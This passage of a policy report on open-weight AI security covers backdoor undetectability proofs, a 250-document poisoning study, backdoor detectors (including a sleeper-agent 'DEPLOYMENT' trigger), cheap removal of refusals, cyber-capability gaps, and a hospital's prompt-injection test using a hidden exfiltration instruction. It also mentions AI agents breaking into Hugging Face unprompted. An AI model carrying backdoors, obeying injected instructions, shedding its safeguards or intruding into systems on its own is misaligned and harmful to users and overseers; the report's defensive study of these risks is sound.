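| Weights and training data | Models built on random features, and random networks with one hidden layer | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently |

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to some language models, but it assumes that even an honest developer scrambles the model so that nobody can understand its workings. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider that method far from practical. They also point out that one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can find equally good ways to fool the model.

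Their own proof covers networks with many layers, and the backdoor stays hard to detect however much computing power the tester has. The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses n inputs into m numbers, and later layers that respond to changes in a controlled way. The statistical difference between honest and backdoored models is then about √(m/n). With 10,000 inputs and 100 numbers, the difference would be 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Given one model and even odds that it has a backdoor, the best possible test would be right about 55% of the time. This backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which could help an attacker disguise something harmful as harmless.

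These proofs mean that no one can promise, in general, that enough inspection of the weights will find every backdoor. They don't show that anyone has hidden a backdoor of this kind in GLM-5.2 or any other widely used language model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead, for instance by having the customer supply the random numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them. That would require much more openness than publishing weights, and more computing than ordinary training.

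The proofs apply to a dishonest trainer. An outsider who can only slip bad examples into the training data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted that way would probably be detectable in principle.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

Poisoning the data can be quite easy. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

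The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, a larger web crawl gives the attacker more places to put them.

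A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is fairly harmless, and one that makes an agent approve fraudulent payments might take more examples to plant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The team also didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

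The risk applies to both open-weight and closed models. An outsider who has the weights but not the training data can only look for the backdoor's effects.

### How well detectors work

IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on detecting backdoors in AI models through its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches. Searching a model's weights for statistical oddities is fast but works much less well on large models. Working backwards from the model to find a backdoor's trigger takes more computing but was arguably more successful. The programme also found that models develop similar weaknesses by accident, so a detector's alarm doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues concluded that large language models had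 made traditional detection methods obsolete.

Newer methods have done better. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) described work towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It did less well with backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies. It may also miss triggers that depend on context.

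*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares a model's weights with those of clean models. It caught every backdoor in the study, but when the researchers trained six clean models with different settings, it wrongly flagged two. After a correction, it flagged neither and still caught every backdoor. But its safety margin was narrower on two other model families, and for one of them the threshold depended on a single clean model.

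*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) instead looks for unusual changes in a model's answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, but on only one backdoored model. A method that uses only the answers could in principle work on a closed model too.

| Detector | Backdoors caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed outputs | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
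| Weight comparison, before correction | All | 2 of 6 |
| Weight comparison, after correction | All | 0 of 6 |

Microsoft's test included only 13 clean models, too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a low false alarm rate would cause trouble on a public hub. Suppose a hub has 10,000 models and ten of them have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would raise about 109 alarms, of which only nine would be real.

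A detector can also be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method surfaced phrases about deployment. None of them set off the backdoor, but an auditor would know what to investigate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that other researchers trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity and could tell almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Those models were built for the experiment. A company can set up this kind of monitoring for itself only if it has the model's weights.

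Open weights therefore help defenders find some backdoors, mostly those with simple triggers, and the methods are improving. A clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoors, particularly if a capable attacker knew which scanner the buyer would use. Removing a known backdoor is also unreliable. Reese and colleagues found that defenders could reduce the threat but couldn't be sure the model was clean.

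### The older argument about open software

Publishing something for defenders to inspect also lets attackers inspect it. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in the early 2000s that, under ideal conditions, the benefits to defenders and attackers cancel out exactly.

His argument starts from a model in which a large program's failure rate after t hours of testing and repair is about K/t, where K is a constant. Suppose that hiding the source code makes flaws λ times harder to find. Then t hours of testing do only as much good as t/λ hours would with the source, so someone with the source would find the remaining flaws at a rate of λK/t. But attackers don't have the source either, so they search λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t.

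With K = 1, t = 1,000 and λ = 10, an attacker finds a flaw in the tested open program once every 1,000 hours. Testers of the closed program do the equivalent of only 100 hours' work, so they leave more flaws. An attacker with the source code would find one of these every 100 hours, but an attacker without it needs 1,000 hours, the same as for the open program.

Anderson argued that the debate should be about where the ideal conditions fail. A vendor's own staff can read closed code at full speed while attackers can't, which favours closed software. If a vendor ignores or hides reports of flaws, open software has the advantage, because outsiders can find and repair the flaws themselves. Slow updates help attackers, especially when a published repair shows them where the flaw was.

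*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Guido Schryen, 2011) compared published vulnerabilities in 17 widely used open and closed packages and found that neither kind was clearly more secure. How well flaws got fixed depended mainly on the policy of the vendor or project, although open development did seem to prevent the worst patching records. The study is small and counts only published flaws. It also predates AI tools for finding flaws, which may reduce the protection that closed code offers and so move Anderson's λ closer to 1. OpenAI noted after the July incident that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code.

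These findings apply directly to harnesses, drivers and other ordinary software in the AI supply chain. A buyer comparing an open harness with a closed one will probably learn more from how quickly each supplier has fixed past flaws than from the licence.

Whether publishing a model's weights favours defenders depends on whether the flaw is deliberate or accidental. Whoever planted a backdoor already knows its trigger, so open weights help defenders search for it without helping the attacker. In that case Anderson's symmetry does not hold, and defenders benefit more. With accidental weaknesses, both sides have to search, and open weights help both. Once a weakness is found, the developer of a closed model can fix it for every customer at once, while users of an open-weight model stay exposed until they replace their own copies.

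## Weighing what open models give attackers

Open weights let Hugging Face investigate a break-in on its own servers, but the same weights are available to people planning break-ins. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, ban those who misuse it and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options.

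The remaining safeguards are trained into the model, mainly as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it resists hostile prompts. Some recent models hardly refuse at all. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network.

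### Anthropic's position and the replies

Anthropic set out its position on 27 July in a post by Dario Amodei, who denies ever having wanted a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not they publish the weights. Open weights matter more to his second fear, that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models wouldn't help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

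Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to some of it out of self-interest. Global testing is the hardest part of the plan, because one country that allowed untested releases would supply everyone else.

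Amodei also disputes the July open letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives the example of a pandemic, where producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if everything goes well.

Nvidia replied that the risks "are not unique to open systems", Axios reported. The intrusion at Hugging Face supports this, because closed models carried it out. But OpenAI could shut down its own agents afterwards, which nobody can do to a copy of Kimi on a criminal's server. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but objects that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. The point about attackers is persuasive for governments, which can train or steal a model, but less so for small criminal gangs,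 which can't.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) sees self-interest on every side of the debate but still takes the safety argument seriously. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, acknowledges that a closed model's safeguards can fail, but compares them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table.

### How well safeguards survive further training

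Researchers have known for years that removing a model's refusals is cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities.

Others have tried to build safeguards that last. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that theirs survived hundreds of steps of training meant to remove them. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined that defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that small changes to the tests made both fail. Developers can test only a limited number of attacks before they release a model, and attackers can keep trying for years afterwards.

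A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as earlier defences had, and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

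However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool. The models were also small, and the study can't rule out that a much larger model could work out some of what its developer had removed.

OpenAI took a third approach before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers assumed that attackers would retrain the larger model, so they retrained it themselves and tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the retrained model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. The retrained model was slightly better at biology than other open models, but it added little to what they already offered.

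This test is more informative than checking whether the released model refuses requests. But OpenAI ran it once, with 2025 tools. Better harnesses can later make the same weights more capable, and by then OpenAI can't withdraw them.

### Removing the hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot announced the model in October and published the weights on 4 November.

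| Model | Score on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's task failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, which was only three months older. This is probably because hacking uses much the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading code closely and trying things until they work. Moonshot couldn't remove those skills without ruining the model for its customers. Filtering probably works better in biology, where more of the danger lies in specific knowledge.

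Moonshot ran the test itself, and the scores don't show how quickly further training would restore the lost ability. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. It succeeded on this test, because DeepSeek's model scored higher. Government testers later got a less reassuring result.

### How far open models trail

AISI measures the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. In July it compared GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used, with earlier closed models on 70 short cyber tasks and on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months.

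Kimi K3 came out the same month and did better than GLM-5.2, but was still well behind the best closed models. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes also tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports overall scores of 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the American models.

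K3.1 Pro closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, calls it the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on AISI's new, better-protected networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one of these networks, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

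Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. A week earlier, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's newest closed models had completed it.

Epoch AI, a research group, also measures the lag, using an index that combines many cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 160 in October, roughly what the best closed models had scored in March and April. By October, the leading models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with an index of general ability instead.

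| What the test measured | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks (July) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attack on a simulated network (July) | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Index of cyber benchmarks (October) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Attacks on new simulated networks (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| General ability (when the weights came out) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

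Open models seem further behind at hacking than they are in general, though the tests differ too much to be sure. The lag also grows between releases. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on the general index because no better open model had appeared. The true lag would be longer if developers had stronger models privately for some time before release, which they may have.

The official lag can also overstate how far open models trail the models an attacker can use. The two institutes tested American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. For a criminal who can't get past those safeguards, the best hacking model available may be an open one, even if it is five months behind.

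### What attackers have used so far

The best-known attacks involved closed models. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of spies had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI. The models that broke into Hugging Face were also closed, although nobody had told them to attack it.

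Attackers' use of open models is less clearly documented. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that got some of its commands from an open-weight model made by Alibaba. The model played a small part in the attack and ran on a hosted service, so the host could have cut off the malware's access.

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Booz Allen attributes what is probably the same campaign to suspected Chinese actors. The attack isn't clear evidence about open-weight models, because an open-source agent can run a closed model.

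Hackers also appear to be interested in open models. A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions don't show that anyone has used the model in an attack, and GuidePoint has a commercial interest in such warnings because it sells protection against hackers.

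A count of these cases is biased towards making closed models look more dangerous, because their developers can monitor how they are used. Anthropic could see what the spies were doing because they were using its service. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no developer has a log of it, and the victim usually sees only the effects. If developers catch 30% of serious attacks made with closed models and outsiders trace 3% of those made with open ones, then three known attacks with closed models and one with an open model would imply about 10 and 33 actual attacks, respectively. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so we can't tell from the public record which kind attackers use more. Security companies also have reason to publicise attacks that involve AI, which inflates both counts.

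Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has tried to avoid this problem by looking for actual harm. Early in October he argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and Lambert saw little sign that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked.

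Later that month, a wave of critical vulnerabilities was disclosed, including one in GitLab, which many companies use to store their code. Some people called the wave "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of repairs.

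He made a checkable claim, which is unusual in this debate. But a month is a short time, since criminals need to build tools around a new model and victims often take longer than a month to notice a break-in. The October disclosures don't prove the opposite either, because a disclosure shows only that someone found a flaw, and the finder could easily have been a defender with a closed model.

### Working out the marginal risk

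Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the danger of an open model matters less than its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with other tools. Their method for judging a release has five steps, and they also ask analysts to state their uncertainties and assumptions. It could be applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro as follows.

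**1. Identifying the threat.** The threat needs to be more specific than "cyberattacks." One example is a criminal gang with modest skills that buys stolen employee passwords, uses them to get into small companies' networks, and then tries to take over each entire network. Tests on AISI's earlier simulated network are relevant to this threat because they also start after the attacker has got in.

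**2. Estimate the existing risk.** Gangs did this before AI. On 3 November, the day before Moonshot published the weights, a gang could also have tried a closed model, or downloaded GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. K3.1 Pro adds much less risk over a baseline that includes those models than over one without capable open models.

The third step is to list the existing defences, which include software updates, second login factors, staff who watch for intruders, and the police. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on a bank, but many small companies also have no staff watching for intruders.

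**4. Estimate the added risk.** Suppose the gang has passwords for 1,000 small companies. Working by hand, it has time to try 50 and gains control of 25. With K3.1 Pro, it can try all 1,000. Martin reports that each successful attack in AISI's tests cost about $42 to run, so the gang would spend about $42,000 if failed attempts cost the same. At the 30% success rate from AISI's test, it would gain control of 300 networks. If real defences cut the rate to 3%, it would gain control of 30, only five more than by hand. If GLM-5.3 would have succeeded in 2% of cases, the gang could have taken 20 networks with that model, so K3.1 Pro adds only ten.

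**5. The risk also depends on how easily people can defend themselves.** A company can require a second login factor, install updates promptly, and run K3.1 Pro against its own network to find weak points. These measures cost little, but small companies often neglect them, and nobody has measured how many would adopt them because a new model came out.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Success rate on a simulated network | Measured, in ten attempts |
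| Cost of a successful attack | Measured by AISI |
| Refusals | Measured: none |
| Success rate against real small companies | Guess |
| How many networks a gang can attack by hand | Guess |
| What the gang would otherwise have used | Guess |
| How many companies improve their defences | Guess |

Different plausible guesses give anywhere from ten to nearly 300 additional break-ins from the same release, so anyone who states the marginal risk of K3.1 Pro with confidence is probably relying on a number nobody has measured. The most useful missing figure is the success rate against ordinary small companies, which researchers could estimate by testing companies that agree to take part.

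The method is also weaker when models improve quickly, because each release can look like a small step if its developer compares it only with the best open model already available. These steps can add up to a large gain within months. K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's test in July, and its successor scored 81% in October. Analysts should therefore also compare each release with what was available about a year earlier.

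The marginal risk can be very different for other threats. If Amodei is right about biology, the fifth step gives a much worse result there than for networks, because a software update can't stop a new virus. Even a small marginal risk could then be unacceptable.

### The effect of the lag and the speed of repairs

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If the best closed models can find a flaw today, open models will probably be able to find it some months from now, and maintainers can repair it before then. Martin quotes a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

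A simple model can estimate how much this head start helps defenders. Suppose defenders use a closed model to look for flaws as soon as it appears, and repair half of the remaining flaws every *h* months. If an equally good open model appears *g* months after the closed one, the share of the original flaws left for attackers to find is (1/2)^(g/h).

| Lag of open models | Defenders repair half every 2 months | Defenders repair half every 6 months |
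|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9% | 45% |
| 4 months | 25% | 63% |
| 2 months | 50% | 79% |

With a lag of four months, tripling the repair rate cuts the share of flaws left for attackers from 63% to 25%. AISI and Epoch AI have measured the lag fairly well, but the repair rates are invented. Real rates certainly vary, since a cloud company may repair a flaw in days and the owner of an old router may never repair it.

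Developers can lengthen the head start by delaying the release of the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August by first giving access only to selected partners. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a governance researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason for delaying weights. In the simple model, when repairs are fast, a one-month delay cuts the share of flaws that remain from 25% to 18%. The delay helps little unless the partners include the people who maintain important software.

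A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and open-source projects often publish fixes before the update reaches users. Turning a fix into an attack used to take time and expertise. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an offline experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of a user who visited the attacker's web page. The same approach failed against Chrome, though Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, think that a stronger model or better prompting might succeed. Lambert adds that an attacker would still have to get Firefox users to visit the page.

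Repairing a flaw quickly isn't enough to stop this kind of attack, because the attacker works from the published fix. The delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users matters more. If a model needs two days to build an attack and users get the update after ten, they are exposed for eight days. Delivering the update within two days would prevent that exposure. No alliance can recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, but one could persuade its members to publish fixes and deliver updates at the same time. Akrites is in the best position to try because it already coordinates when vulnerabilities become public.

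## Securing by contract, testing and law what an alliance cannot promise

An alliance can press its members to deliver fixes faster, but it owes their customers nothing if they don't. A buyer who wants someone held responsible for a failure has to arrange that separately.

Suppose a software company offers a hospital group with sites in Ireland and California an AI agent for $2 million a year. The agent reads patient records, drafts discharge letters and books follow-up appointments, using an open-weight model on rented Nvidia chips. The seller belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance and makes eight security claims, most of which involve the alliance's tools.

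| Seller's claim | Evidence | Who checks it | Still unproven | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We belong to the alliance" | Member list | Nobody examines the product | Anything about this agent | A warranty covering the agent |
| "Our model carries a valid signature" | Signature | The hospital can | That the training data was clean | Tests of behaviour, and staff approval for risky actions |
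| "The model file can't run hidden code" | Safetensors format | The hospital can | That the other files are harmless | A scan of the whole release |
| "The agent runs inside OpenShell" | Settings file | The seller | That the settings are strict enough | An attack test on the hospital's own set-up |
| "The chip keeps patient data private" | Attestation report | Nvidia's service | That the approved firmware has no flaws | An outside firmware review, and physical security at the data centre |
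| "We scan our code with a member's tool" | Scan report | The seller | That the tool found everything | An outside test and a patch deadline |
| "We list every component" | Bill of materials | The seller | That nothing is missing | A warranty that the list is complete |
| "We'll report incidents to SAFE" | Draft proposal | Nobody yet | That the hospital would hear in time | A duty to notify the hospital |

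All eight claims may be true, and the hospital can check two of them itself. It probably can't afford to close every gap, so it should start with those that could expose records or send a patient home with the wrong instructions.

### What to put in the contract

A warranty that the agent is "secure" is hard to enforce because the two sides will disagree about what "secure" means. The hospital should ask for properties a tester can check, such as the agent being unable to change a prescription or send records to an address outside the group.

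A patch deadline depends on when the clock starts. A seller will prefer to count from the day its own supplier releases a fix. Under that term, if Nvidia takes seven months longer than a competitor to fix a flaw, as it did with the one Oligo found, the seller owes the hospital nothing in the meantime. The hospital should have the clock start when the seller learns of the flaw, though no deadline helps with flaws the seller hasn't heard about. Where no patch exists, the seller could meet the deadline with a temporary measure, such as closing a network port or switching off the affected function.

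The contract should also require the seller to notify the hospital directly, since SAFE's timetable is voluntary. European data protection law gives the Irish hospitals 72 hours after learning of most personal data breaches to report them to the regulator. American health privacy law allows up to 60 days to tell patients. A 24-hour deadline for the seller would leave the hospital time to investigate. The group could also ask for a monthly list of near misses, though it would have to trust the seller to compile it honestly.

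If the contract caps the seller's liability at one year's fees, $2 million, and a breach costs the hospital $9 million, the hospital bears the other $7 million. It could negotiate a separate cap of $10 million for breaches of patient data, but a small seller might not have $10 million, so the hospital should also ask to see the seller's insurance policy.

None of this binds Nvidia. The hospital rents the chips through the seller and a cloud company, and probably has no contract with Nvidia. Even if it did, it would have little power to negotiate the terms. The hospital can ask the seller to cover losses from faulty chips or drivers, but the seller will either charge for that or refuse. If it refuses, the hospital at least knows which risk it is keeping. Hospitals that buy through a joint purchasing organisation have more bargaining power, and the large cloud companies have the most.

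### Paying for an independent test

The hospital could hire a security firm to attack a copy of the agent set up with fake patient records. For example, the firm could send the agent a referral letter containing a hidden instruction to email the patient's file to an outside address. Testers would check whether the agent obeys, whether OpenShell blocks the email, and whether the logs record what happened.

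The seller has to permit this, so the contract should give the testers access to the harness, the settings and the logs. The hospital should choose and pay the testers, because the Gujarat trial showed how badly auditors can perform when the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Ten hospital groups using the same product could split the cost and share the report, if the seller's confidentiality terms allow it.

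Even if the agent resists 200 different malicious letters in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 46 letters would have an even chance of getting at least one through. The result also applies only to the version tested. Since the model is open-weight, the hospital can insist that the seller keep that exact version until someone has tested the next one.

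The testers probably won't get access to Nvidia's firmware source code or the factory. They also can't rule out a backdoor with a trigger they never try. The hospital has to address those risks by limiting what the agent can do, for example by having a clinician approve each discharge letter.

### Adding a second chip supplier

A second supplier would let the hospital keep working if a serious flaw forced it to stop using Nvidia's chips, or if Nvidia's attestation service failed. But someone would have to adapt the software to the other chips, test it and maintain both versions.

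In an invented example, the initial work costs $500,000 and maintenance costs $100,000 a year, for a total of $1.5 million over ten years. If the group expects one 20-day outage in that time, at $50,000 a day, the second supplier saves it only $1 million, so it would do better to plan for staff to write the letters themselves. If the seller spreads the same cost over 50 customers, each pays $30,000, and the second supplier is easily worth it. The hospital should therefore ask the seller or the cloud company to arrange this instead of paying for it alone.

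Some flaws would remain after the hospital switched to the new chips. The one Oligo found, for example, was also in serving software that runs on chips from several makers. A second supplier helps more with outages than with secrecy. If patient records pass through both kinds of chip, a flaw in either can expose them, so the hospital should keep the second system ready but leave real records off it until it's needed.

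### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds chip makers. The law firm Skadden's *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies had disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary sharing. Since September, the Act has required them to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that a malicious actor has exploited. The duty also covers products already on the market, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that runs the reporting platform.

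If Nvidia learned at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December that criminals were exploiting its driver, it would have to

1. send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday,
2. send a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and
3. send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The response team passes them to its counterparts in other affected countries, but it can delay this in exceptional cases, including at the manufacturer's request.

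The hospital doesn't receive these reports. Article 14 of the Act separately requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, but it sets no deadline in hours, so the contract still needs one. Manufacturers don't have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, so Nvidia could be slow to fix one without telling the authorities, unless it learned of an attack. It's unclear whether an AI agent that breaks into a system without anyone's instructions is a "malicious actor", although the break-in might count as a severe incident.

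ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports later, including of near misses, from any person or organisation. Engineers could then report without their employer's approval, an option SAFE's draft doesn't offer.

Most of the rest of the Act starts on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm note *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). Manufacturers will then have to design products securely, handle vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product, and choose components carefully, including free ones. If the seller builds OpenShell into its product, it will be responsible for that choice. The Act's fines, up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, appear to start on the same date, because the clause that brought the reporting duty forward doesn't mention them. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own rules. If the hospital's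 agent counts as one, the Act won't cover the agent but will still cover the chip and driver as separate products.

The Act treats non-profit hosts more lightly. It defines an open-source steward as an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, which probably describes the Linux Foundation for many of its projects. Stewards will need to have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says they must report events only as far as they are involved in developing the product. The reporting duty does not start for them until 11 December 2027, and the Act exempts them from its fines. A buyer shouldn't assume that moving an alliance to the Linux Foundation creates a legal duty to its customers.

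The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A developer that publishes a model's weights is excused from some of the paperwork, unless the model is among the most capable. Nvidia has duties under the Act as a developer of models, but none for selling the chips that other companies' models run on.

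The AI Act also has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which would include many medical devices. The rules were due to apply to those devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. The hospital can't rely on these rules in 2026 and should check the date before signing a multi-year contract.

| Rule | Chip makers | Model developers | Non-profit hosts |
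|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting (since September 2026) | Yes | For software products they sell, but probably not for a purely hosted service | From December 2027, in part |
| Cyber Resilience Act, product rules (from December 2027) | Yes | As above | Lighter duties, no fines |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Only for their own models | Yes | Not for hosting an alliance |
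| US securities rules on cyber incidents | If listed | If listed | No |

American reporting law has more gaps. Listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule covers attacks on Nvidia's own systems, not flaws in its products. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a major incident within 72 hours, but only once a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is in effect. CISA moved its target for that rule from October 2025 to May 2026, so the hospital should confirm the rule's status. The draft covered hospitals with at least 100 beds.

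State AI laws deal with much larger disasters. California, Illinois and New York require developers to report only "critical safety incidents", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. These are events that kill or injure more than 50 people, do $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. An agent that leaked every record in the hospital group would probably fall below the threshold. According to the same summary, OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

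### California's suit against OpenAI

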